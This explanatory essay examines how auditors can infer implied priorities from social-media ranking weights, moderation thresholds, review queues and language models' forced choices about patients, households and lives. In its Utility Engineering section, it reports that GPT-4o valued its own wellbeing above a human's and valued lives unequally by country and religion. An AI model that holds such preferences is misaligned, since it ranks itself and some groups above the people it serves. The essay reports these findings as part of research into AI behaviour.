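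Even the 2023 figures differ between sources. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, values a reply at 27 reposts rather than 27 likes. It apparently used an earlier version of the file, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* mentions that Twitter revised the weights once after the release. A repost counted twice as much as a like, so the revision would have halved the value of a reply within weeks.

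### Why the weights are not values

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code released in August, explains that the formula uses the predicted probability that a particular reader will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. Many people were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If the predicted probability of a report rises by a tenth of a percentage point, the score falls by 0.234, about as much as it would if the probability of a like dropped by 47 percentage points.

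According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how often people take each action and how much X values it. Suppose a typical post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.01% chance of a report. With weights of 0.5 and −234, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.023. An engineer who only wanted the two predictions to matter about equally would have chosen nearly the same weights. The 468-to-1 ratio between them therefore isn't a measure of how bad X considers a report. Similarly, blocking is more drastic than muting but has about half the weight, possibly because mutes are rarer.

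Operators also change the weights to correct side effects. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, because angry replies led the system to show people more of what had angered them. In July, X had therefore given replies to friends' posts what Bier called a "15x boost". The published code instead adds 15 to the weight, which quadruples it from 5 to 20. More recently, according to Mick, X has started to check for labels on posts that fish for replies, and X writes in its description of these labels that predicted replies to such posts do not count in the ranking. X would have no reason to do this if it valued replies for their own sake.

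### Priorities among authors

Some parts of X's code depend on who wrote the post. X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the reader doesn't follow the author, so a stranger's post must score 1.33 times as high before the multiplier to reach the same place. Replies and reposts by people the reader follows get the same reduction. If an author has several posts competing for one feed, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, with a minimum of 25% for later posts. Some new posts by small accounts get a trial place around position 15 or 16. In August, authors needed fewer than 1,000 followers to qualify, and Mick now puts the limit at 50,000.

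These multipliers are in the same position in the formula as the welfare weight in Björkegren and colleagues' equation, where one factor for the person multiplies the whole sum of outcomes. But here the sum consists of predicted clicks and replies, not of benefits to the author or reader. The 0.75 would be a welfare weight on strangers only if a predicted reply were a good measure of what the author gains from being seen. Readers may also enjoy posts more when they come from people they chose to follow, which would explain the 0.75 without a welfare weight.

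### Whose benefit counts?

An auditor has to decide whose benefit to measure before calculating implied weights for a feed. The reader gets something to read, the author gets an audience, and the advertiser gets a chance to sell something. A post may also affect people who never see it, if it insults them or spreads a rumour about them.

Suppose a platform has one place to fill in a feed and chooses a post that mocks a local teacher over one that explains how to fix a tap. The table gives the effect on each person as the number of cents they would pay to get it. A negative number is the amount they would pay to avoid it.

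| | Mocking post | Repair post |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | −1 | 2 |
| Author | 3 | 1 |
| Teacher | −1 | 0 |

If only the reader counts, no positive weight on the reader's interests can justify the choice. If the auditor also counts the author, with a weight of $w$ relative to the reader, the choice is optimal when $-1 + 3w \ge 2 + w$, so a cent to the author must count at least 1.5 times as much as a cent to the reader. If the teacher counts as much as the reader, that minimum rises to 2. If the auditor measures only advertising revenue, the choice might need no special weights, because the mocking post may well keep people on the site longer.

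Posts compete for places within a single reader's feed, so a post shown to Anna doesn't displace one from Boris's feed. The order of posts can therefore show how the platform ranks authors, or how it trades off one effect on a reader against another, but not whether Anna matters more to it than Boris.

Decisions about the formula are different, because the same weights apply to everybody. Suppose a higher weight on replies would make the feed 2 units better for the 30% of readers who enjoy arguments and 1 unit worse for the other 70%. Per hundred readers, the gain is 60 units and the loss is 70. A platform that makes the change acts as if a unit for the readers who enjoy arguments counted at least 1.17 times as much as a unit for the rest (70 divided by 60). An auditor can use this calculation only if they know how much each group gains or loses.

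### What do readers gain from a ranked feed?

Time spent on a platform isn't proof of benefit, so usage figures alone don't show whether ranked feeds are better for users than chronological ones. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In Meta's experiments in 2020, partly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures, but also studies in which people regretted much of their use.

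Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users directly about tweets from their feeds. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the screen while it did so that nobody saw them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They then showed each person the two sets mixed in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

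On average, people rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. If a standard deviation were 0.8 points on a scale where "no" is −1, "indifferent" is 0 and "yes" is 1, the overall gain would equal about one tweet in twenty moving up a step, and the political loss would equal about one in seven moving down. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24). They made readers angrier, but also a little happier.

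Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see among the twenty or so they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that counts only the reader's wishes would therefore do little for the people the reader enjoys seeing attacked. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell a good deal, with no increase in tweets from the reader's own side. That rule gives third parties some weight, but only when the reader has no preference between tweets.

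*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study that looks at values instead of ratings. The researchers collected both the ranked and the chronological feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Each user filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance, and the researchers assessed the posts on the same scale. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to clash with them.

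Replies seem to explain the result. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's summary, says that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein describes this disagreement more narrowly, as appearing when people reply. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, the researchers suggest that this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. A single formula can therefore affect two groups of readers quite differently even if nobody intended it.

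This study was observational, and its data predate X's change to the weight on replies. Also, a post that clashes with someone's values isn't necessarily bad for them, because they may want to know what the other side thinks. Epstein suspects that many people do, and concedes that the 19 values may not include this wish.

A feed ranked by readers' own values would look very different from X's. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) re-ranked people's feeds this way in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average rank correlation with X's order was 0.06, so a pair of posts came out in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants could tell the new feed from the original without labels, though less well when they had adjusted many values at once. Their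 ability to recognise the new feed does not show that they were better off with it.

Two smaller studies give some idea of why wishes and behaviour differ. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable sources. When the participants built a feed for an imaginary person, they found it more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. The study excluded people without such a gap, so the interviews can't show how common it is, but the recruitment figures suggest that only about one in ten people screened lacked one. El Malki and colleagues had 15 users of Bluesky, a smaller network, describe the feed they wanted in plain language. The users liked the control but found the work tiring, so people who say they want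 a better feed may still not want to design it themselves.

In the most rigorous experiment on a live feed, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off ranking on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. An auditor could include changes of opinion as an outcome, but people would disagree along political lines about whether to give them positive or negative weight.

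### From ratings to implied weights

Feeds are easier to audit than hospitals in one respect, because a researcher can show a reader the post that the algorithm left out, while nobody can find out how a patient who didn't get an intensive care bed would have done in it. Milli and colleagues showed readers the omitted posts, so the ratings they collected come close to a per-case benefit, which is the value of the post that got the place minus the value of the one it displaced.

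An auditor could use such ratings to estimate an impact weight for replies. Suppose that posts that just make it into a reader's first ten have an average rating of 0.2 and a 3% chance of a reply, while posts that just miss have an average rating of 0.5 and a 1% chance. If nothing else differs, the platform gives up 0.3 rating points for an extra 0.02 replies. So it is acting as if one reply were worth at least 15 points, as much as turning seven or eight posts from "no" into "yes".

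No published study supports this calculation for a real feed. Milli and colleagues report averages over the first ten tweets, which have the same weakness as averages in bias tests, because an auditor needs figures for the posts at the margin. Their participants were also younger than Twitter users overall (53% were under 35, compared with 33% in a national survey) and more often Democrats. A rating of one tweet misses effects that build up slowly, such as a habit of checking the phone at night. An experiment like the one by Gauthier and colleagues can capture slow effects, but only for the feed as a whole, so it can't show which posts caused them. None of these studies estimates what authors or advertisers gain.

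Ratings may also misrepresent readers' interests. People sometimes give the answer they think they should, which is why Kim and colleagues asked participants to choose for an imaginary person. A feed full of quarrels seems to give readers' interests a low weight if an auditor measures benefit by ratings, but to serve readers well if the auditor measures it by engagement. The auditor cannot tell from the order of the posts which measure is right.

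### What a removal threshold implies

Moderation gives a simpler calculation, based on the odds at the cutoff as in the bail example. Suppose a program estimates the probability $p$ that a post breaks the rules. Removing the post is a mistake with probability $1-p$, and leaving it up is a mistake with probability $p$. Let $C_W$ be the cost of a wrongful removal and $C_M$ the cost of a missed violation. Removing the post is better when

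$$(1-p)\,C_W < p\,C_M$$

At the threshold the two sides are equal, so

$$\frac{C_W}{C_M} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A platform that removes posts when the probability that they break its rules is above 0.80 is acting as if a wrongful removal were 4 times as bad as a missed violation, or 19 times as bad if the threshold is 0.95.

| Threshold | Wrongful removal counts, relative to a missed violation |
|---|---|
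| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

The ratio rises steeply near the top of the scale, so small errors in the probabilities matter most there. The formula requires calibrated probabilities, which means that 95% of posts with a score of 0.95 must break the rules. If only 85% do, the threshold of 0.95 implies a ratio of 5.7 instead of 19. Raw scores are often not calibrated, and they may be too high for posts in some dialects or languages but not in others.

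The formula also assumes that every missed violation is equally harmful, and so is every wrongful removal. Suppose instead that a missed death threat does ten times the harm of a missed insult, and that a wrongful removal does as much harm as 19 missed insults, whatever the post was suspected of. A wrongful removal is then only as bad as 1.9 missed threats, so the right threshold for threats is 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. A platform that uses 0.95 for both is acting as if wrongly removing a suspected threat were ten times as bad as wrongly removing a suspected insult.

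Differences in reach may matter less than they seem to. If one post will reach a thousand times as many people as another, leaving it up does more harm if it breaks the rules, but wrongly removing it also takes more away from its author and readers. The ratio of the two harms stays the same if both grow in proportion to the audience, but often they don't. For example, a post that reveals somebody's home address does great damage even if only one dangerous person reads it.

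X's code applies unequal thresholds. A post has to pass 26 more checks before X will show it to people who don't follow the author, and some of the spam filters for strangers' posts catch more spam but make more mistakes. If X removed strangers' posts when the probability of a violation reached 0.6, and followed authors' posts when it reached 0.9, a wrongful removal would count 1.5 times as much as a missed violation for a stranger and 9 times as much for an author the reader follows. The gap probably reflects a real difference in harm rather than favouritism, because a reader loses less by missing a stranger's recommended post than by missing a post they asked for.

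### Meta's change in January 2025

In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would require much higher confidence that a post broke the rules before its systems removed it. The company would still search automatically for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, but would act on less serious ones only after somebody reported them. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, acknowledged that the company would miss more harmful content but remove fewer innocent people's posts.

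Meta did not publish the old or new thresholds, so the size of the change is unknown. But if the probabilities meant the same before and after, the announcement implies that Meta began to give wrongful removals more weight relative to missed violations. In a hypothetical move from 0.80 to 0.95, Meta would have gone from treating one wrongful removal as being as bad as 4 missed violations to treating it as being as bad as 19.

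That condition may well have failed. Meta said it made the change partly because it had been making too many mistakes. Suppose it had discovered that posts with a score of 0.80 broke the rules only 60% of the time, and that a score of 0.95 was needed for a true probability of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would then have corrected for the software's inflated scores, and Meta's target ratio would have stayed at 4. Zuckerberg's remark suggests that the company also wanted a different balance. Without calibration data, an auditor can't tell how much of the change came from correcting the scores and how much from wanting a different balance.

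One of Meta's own figures gives a rough upper limit on how much more the old policy counted a wrongful removal than a missed violation. The company estimated that one or two out of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which would mean that 80% to 90% of removed posts broke the rules. If all removals had come from one calibrated threshold, the formula would put the limit at 4 times for 80% and 9 times for 90%. The actual ratio would be lower, because these percentages are averages and the posts nearest the threshold must have been more doubtful. The limit is only rough because Meta had many policies, and people made some of the decisions.

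The posts affected by the change would be more informative than the averages. Suppose 1,000 posts a day fall between the old and new thresholds, and careful review shows that 880 of them break the rules. The change then prevents 120 wrongful removals a day but misses 880 violations. It is an improvement only if a wrongful removal counts at least 7.3 times as much as a missed violation (880 divided by 120). Meta could find these numbers by having people review a random sample of posts in that range, whether or not the software removed them. This is easier than filling in missing outcomes in medicine, because a reviewer can judge whether a post broke the rules even if nobody ever saw it. The review would still not show how much harm a removed post would have done.

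Waiting for reports before removing posts also implies priorities. Suppose two posts each have a 97% probability of containing a minor insult, but only one has been reported. If Meta removes that one and leaves the other, it is acting as if wrongly removing the unreported post were at least 32 times as bad as missing the insult. A more natural explanation is that the report shows somebody minded, so the harm is greater. Relying on reports works well for insults aimed at people who see them, but badly in private groups whose members all enjoy the insults, since nobody there will report them.

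### Review queues

Platforms send uncertain cases to human reviewers, whose time is scarce, so the order of the queue is an allocation in the same sense as a waiting list for livers. Meta has described ranking this queue by how serious the suspected violation is, how widely the post is likely to spread, and how likely it is to break the rules. An operator who wants each minute of review to prevent as much harm as possible would multiply the three:

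$$\text{priority} = \frac{p \times \text{severity} \times \text{views still to come}}{\text{minutes needed for the review}}$$

The estimate of harm should count only future views, because a review can't prevent harm that has already happened. Suppose one post has a 90% probability of breaking the rules, a severity of 1 and a million views already, but will get only 20,000 more. Another has a probability of 50%, a severity of 3 and few views so far, but will get 40,000 more. If both take a minute to review, checking the first now prevents 18,000 units of expected harm and checking the second prevents 60,000. A queue ordered by past views would put the first post ahead. An auditor might then wrongly infer that the platform counts harm to the first post's readers at least 3.3 times as much as harm to the second's, when it had only used a poor measure of reach. The triage model that ranked patients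 by risk of death had the same kind of flaw.

A queue can also look biased even when it weights every reader equally. Posts in a language with few speakers get fewer views, so they wait longer under this formula. People may object because they think each community deserves a minimum of protection, which is a claim about weights. They may also think a small community suffers more from each abusive post, which is a claim about benefits that evidence could settle. Multiplying by views also understates harm to a single target. A threat that ten people will see ranks below an equally certain false rumour that 100,000 people will see, unless the threat's severity is at least 10,000 times as high.

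### What outsiders can check

The weights in X's ranking formula are public, so an auditor doesn't have to infer them from the feed's decisions. But according to *What's missing*, an anonymous list of the gaps in the August release, X withheld the ad auction and the trained parameters of Phoenix, the model that makes the predictions. The list also reports that X replaced several of the severity cutoffs for moderation with 9.99. An outsider therefore knows that a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like, but not which of two real posts has the higher predicted chance of a reply.

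Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run some of the systems themselves. Running them on invented posts would show how the formula behaves, but the result would depend on the predictions substituted for X's own. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argued of the 2023 code that the data matter much more than the code, because a model's behaviour comes mainly from what it learned about users. Before the August release, the computer scientist John Thickstun called X's code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) and complained that it gave only a pretence of transparency. The August release partly answered this complaint by including the weights, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the live service uses the published settings.

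Auditors can observe what a feed shows. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses software agents to browse both of X's feeds from the same accounts and compares how often each kind of post appears. If 12% of posts in the ranked feed are about immigration and 10% in the chronological one, the ranked feed amplifies the subject by 20%. This difference reflects both ranking and the pool of available posts, since the ranked feed also draws on accounts the user doesn't follow. The comparison also measures only exposure, so to infer implied weights, an auditor would have to add ratings from real readers, such as those that Milli and colleagues collected, for the posts on either side of the ranking cutoff.

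Outsiders have even less data on moderation. X lets users who post regularly download a file that shows whether it has labelled their account or posts, which may help them contest a label. The file omits posts X left alone, so an auditor could not work out the threshold from even thousands of these files. Company-wide counts of removals are not enough either. If Meta reported that removals had fallen by a third, the cause could be a higher threshold, fewer violations or users who had stopped reporting them. An auditor could estimate the ratio from a random sample of posts near the threshold, with the program's score for each post and a careful human judgement of whether it broke the rules. A few thousand posts might be enough, but only the platform, or somebody with legal access to its data, can draw the sample.

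## Can a language model's priorities be recovered by asking it to choose?

An auditor of a language model can write the cases, whereas an auditor of a social media feed has to work with the posts that the platform ranked. They can give the model the same two patients a hundred times, change nothing but one patient's age, or swap the patients' order. Because the auditor can ask about any pair of cases, overlap is not a problem. All the model's information about the patients is in the prompt, so its choices can't depend on facts about them that the auditor hasn't seen. The answers are also cheap. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, estimates that 4,800 requests to two small OpenAI models cost about $1.11.

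This makes it easy to find the point where a preference switches. Suppose every prompt states that an intensive care bed would add 10 percentage points to a younger patient's chance of survival, while the older patient's gain rises from one prompt to the next. If the model gives the bed to the younger patient when the older one would gain 20 points, but to the older one at 25, it is acting as if a point for the younger patient counted between 2 and 2.5 times as much as a point for the older one. Hospital records rarely contain such a series of cases.

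### Beliefs about who benefits

That calculation works only because the prompt states how much each patient would gain. If the prompt gives just the patients' ages and the model picks the younger one, it may be giving younger people more weight, or it may be predicting that they will benefit more. Repeating the prompt would not show which explanation is correct.

Even when the gains are stated, the model's choices may not reveal its priorities, because it can add its own predictions. For example, it may assume that a younger survivor will live longer, so that the same gain in survival gives a younger person more years of life.

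Another approach is to ask the model in a separate prompt how much each patient would gain. Suppose it estimates 30 points for the younger patient and 10 for the older one, while the true gains are 10 and 20. By the model's estimates, giving the bed to the younger patient is consistent with weighting both patients' gains equally. By the true figures, a point for the younger patient has to count at least twice as much as a point for the older one. The model's estimates are better for learning what drives the choice, and the true figures are better for learning whom it favours.

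### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to infer a language model's values from its choices. The researchers put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, to compare them in pairs. Each prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers sampled each comparison 20 times, ten with the options in each order.

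From the answers, they estimated an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every outcome, using the formula

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model picks the first of two outcomes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time. The formula serves the same purpose as the logit in the Mexican audit.

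The answers followed a pattern. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of its preferences on pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

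To compare lives, they fitted a curve for each country,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

where $N$ is the number of lives in country $X$. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, they found that about 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives were worth one atheist's. They also found that GPT-4o put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

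These rates depend heavily on how much the number of lives saved affects the model's choices. Suppose $a$ is 1 for American lives, all variances are 1, and one Japanese life has a utility 2.3 higher than one American life. Ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life, because $\ln(10)$ is about 2.3, and the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 95% of the time. Suppose instead that the number of lives barely affects the model's choices, so $a$ is 0.1, and the utility difference is only 0.23. The exchange rate is still 10, but the model would choose the Japanese life just 56% of the time. A rate of 10 can therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or a weak one combined with low sensitivity to the number of lives saved.

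The wording of the question also makes it uncertain whether the answers reveal the model's priorities. A model asked which state of the world it would prefer may treat the options as two pieces of news that could both be true, whereas a doctor with one dose of medicine knows that saving one patient means losing the other. The answers may partly reflect beliefs about how much each person would benefit, since people in Japan live a few years longer on average than people in the United States, but that could explain only a small part of a tenfold difference.

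### Neutral answers

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often chose whichever was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt forces a choice. They found that averaging the choices over both orders of the outcomes, which turns this label bias into an even split, made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

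In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison. When they removed that option, some countries again came out ahead of others. They averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

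The hierarchy on the four-point scale could reflect only how the model breaks ties. Suppose a model counts everybody equally but always picks the Nigerian when forced to choose between one Nigerian and one American. It would still save two Americans over one Nigerian, whereas a model that gave Nigerians three times the weight would save the Nigerian. Only comparisons with unequal numbers can distinguish these models, which favours the exchange-rate method. However, the neutral answers may show only that GPT-4o learned in training to call all lives equal whenever the question allows it.

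Neutral answers are common in other models too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. An auditor who forces a choice will get a number for the weight even when the model would otherwise have declined to rank the options.

### Changes of context

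Mazeika and colleagues tested whether small changes to the prompt affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities remained highly correlated across these variations.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They compared these choices with the ones the models made when asked the question alone. The models, which could reason briefly before answering, were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 50 outcomes, five contexts and 20 repetitions of every pair, each model made 122,500 choices.

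The order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the exchange rates changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, so an auditor who found a rate of 2 in one context might find a rate of nearly 5 in another.

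Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied the most, with a median factor of 3.68, and Llama-3.1-8B the least, with 1.69. So the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences may not mean that their weights carry over better from one task to another. Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none for the other tasks.

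The most extreme shifts deserve some caution because Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's, so the ratio can jump when the second utility is close to zero. If the second utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the exchange rate doubles even though the model's choices have barely changed. They also leave open whether the context changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what a Reddit user would want to read. Under either explanation, it would be unsafe to audit a hospital's triage assistant using weights from a general questionnaire.

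Prices give another test of consistency. If a model's answers imply that one hotel room is worth $50 more than a second, and the second $30 more than a third, the first should be worth $80 more than the third. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies this idea to flights, apartments and hotels, which a model judges for a person who has described what they want. If no single set of dollar values fits the answers, at least one way of asking must give wrong values for that person. A model that passes the test could still be consistently wrong about what the person wants.

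### Choosing between homeless households

A model's choices between lives in different countries are a poor guide to how it would handle a caseworker's files. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where households compete for a small number of places in long-term housing programmes.

The first experiment used ten pairs of households from an earlier study with 458 online participants. One household in each pair would get transitional housing, which includes support from a case manager, and the other would get an emergency shelter. Eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, made each choice ten times under four conditions. In two of these, the prompt included predictions, for each kind of help, of whether each household would need homelessness services again within two years, and one of those two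 left out all other household data.

Given only the household data, most models gave the same answer to the same pair each time, but favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the less vulnerable one in others. Given only the predictions, each model followed a consistent principle. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured households at higher risk of returning, and the other seven favoured those at lower risk. The participants in the earlier study had behaved similarly.

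Like the triage model's ranking of patients by risk of death, neither principle is a welfare weight. Suppose transitional housing would lower one household's risk from 60% to 30% and another's from 20% to 10%. Choosing the first household counts as "vulnerability-oriented", but somebody who weighted everyone equally would make the same choice, because the first household's risk falls by 30 percentage points and the second's by only 10. The two conditions that included predictions for both kinds of help nearly gave an auditor the necessary information, but "low", "medium" and "high" are too coarse to show how much each household would gain.

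In the second experiment, Pokharel and colleagues used two small models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B-chat, to rank real households that had answered intake questionnaires between 2021 and 2024. They ran the models on their own computers to protect the households' privacy. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs, and an algorithm combined the answers into a ranking. They repeated this once for each model, then compared the rankings with each other and with the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability score that more than a thousand North American communities have used. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

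| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 325 | 698 | 561 |
| Llama, first run against second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run against second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama against the vulnerability score (two runs) | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek against the vulnerability score (two runs) | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

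A family's place in the queue would have depended largely on which run the agency used. A shortage of comparisons is unlikely to be the main reason the runs differed, because even in the smallest group each household was compared about 130 times.

The researchers also checked how well each ranking predicted which households had received intensive housing support. Among single adults, the vulnerability score ranked a household that received this support above one that did not 69% of the time. Llama's rankings did so 62% of the time and DeepSeek's 51% to 52%, compared with 50% by chance. For families and young people, no model or official score did better than 57%. Caseworkers can place a household only when suitable housing is available, so no ranking could have predicted their decisions perfectly.

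Agreement with the vulnerability score isn't necessarily a sign of good allocation either. Pokharel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by three of them, which found that caseworkers sometimes favoured less vulnerable households, and that these households gained more from intensive services. An auditor who used vulnerability as the measure of benefit would conclude that the caseworkers gave the most vulnerable too little weight. If the auditor instead used estimates of what each household gained, the same decisions might be compatible with equal weights. A language model that departed from the score because less vulnerable households would gain more could be doing well, but rankings that change this much from run to run are unlikely to reflect such a reason.

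### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. They ran the set 60 times for each model and compared the answers with those of people given the same choices. The models mostly agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed more on dependents. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more.

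The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. People went against the majority 17.31% of the time, while the models did so between 0.24% (Llama-3.3-70B, 2 of 840 answers) and 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time. This makes weights harder to estimate, because a model that always picks the same patient gives only a bound, and the auditor has to change the patients until the answer switches. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when the prompt allowed it, unlike GPT-4o when it compared countries, so an auditor can't assume that a model that is neutral on one question will be neutral on another.

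The prompts did not state how long either patient would live with the kidney. If a model expects a transplant to give a 30-year-old 20 extra years and a 70-year-old 8, choosing the younger patient is optimal even if each of that patient's extra years counts only 0.4 times as much as one of the older patient's. The preference for lighter drinkers could likewise be a judgement about who deserves the kidney or a prediction about whose kidney will last.

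Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, used real records from the American waiting list and found that such predictions can be wrong. They first asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro whether kidneys and patients were compatible by blood type, height and weight. The models were right 69% to 78% of the time without the compatibility criteria in the prompt, and 80% to 88% of the time with them. Even with the criteria, Claude rejected half of the compatible pairs. A model that makes this mistake could pass over a patient it would have favoured had it known the kidney was suitable.

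The models then allocated 20 kidneys, choosing among 15 compatible candidates for each. When the prompt left out blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude chose women more often than their share of the candidates, and Gemini chose men more often. When the prompt included these details, all three came closer to proportional shares. An auditor who tested only one version of the prompt would have got a misleading picture of how the models treat men and women.

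Unequal shares alone don't show unequal weights. For one kidney from a donor with blood type A, all three models ranked the two candidates with type AB lowest. Murray and colleagues suggest that this was because people with type AB can accept a kidney from any blood group and so have more chances of another offer. If so, the models were responding to a smaller benefit, since those two candidates would lose less than the others by missing this kidney.

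### Do the choices form an order?

Before fitting weights, an auditor can check whether a model's choices fit any ranking at all. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, do this by counting circular triads, in which a model puts A above B, B above C and C above A. They use a measure from the 1940s called the coefficient of consistency,

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

where $T$ is the number of circular triads and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible for that many cases. Suppose a model puts household D above three others but ranks those three in a circle. One of the four possible triads is circular and the maximum is two, so $\zeta$ is 0.5. In a large group, $\zeta$ is close to 0 for a model that flips coins, and 0.8 if about 5% of the triads are circular.

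Agreement between runs has to be measured separately from $\zeta$. A program that shuffled the households at random before each run and then answered every question according to that order would have a perfect $\zeta$, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next. Another program might give the same circular answers every time, so its rankings would always agree even though no order fit all its choices.

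The researchers tested three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) on the St. Louis records and on 500 visits to an emergency department. Llama had the fewest circular triads in all four datasets. Qwen's choices were the most consistent between runs in all four, but it had the most circular triads in three. An auditor would therefore have chosen Llama by counting only circular triads, and Qwen by measuring only consistency between runs.

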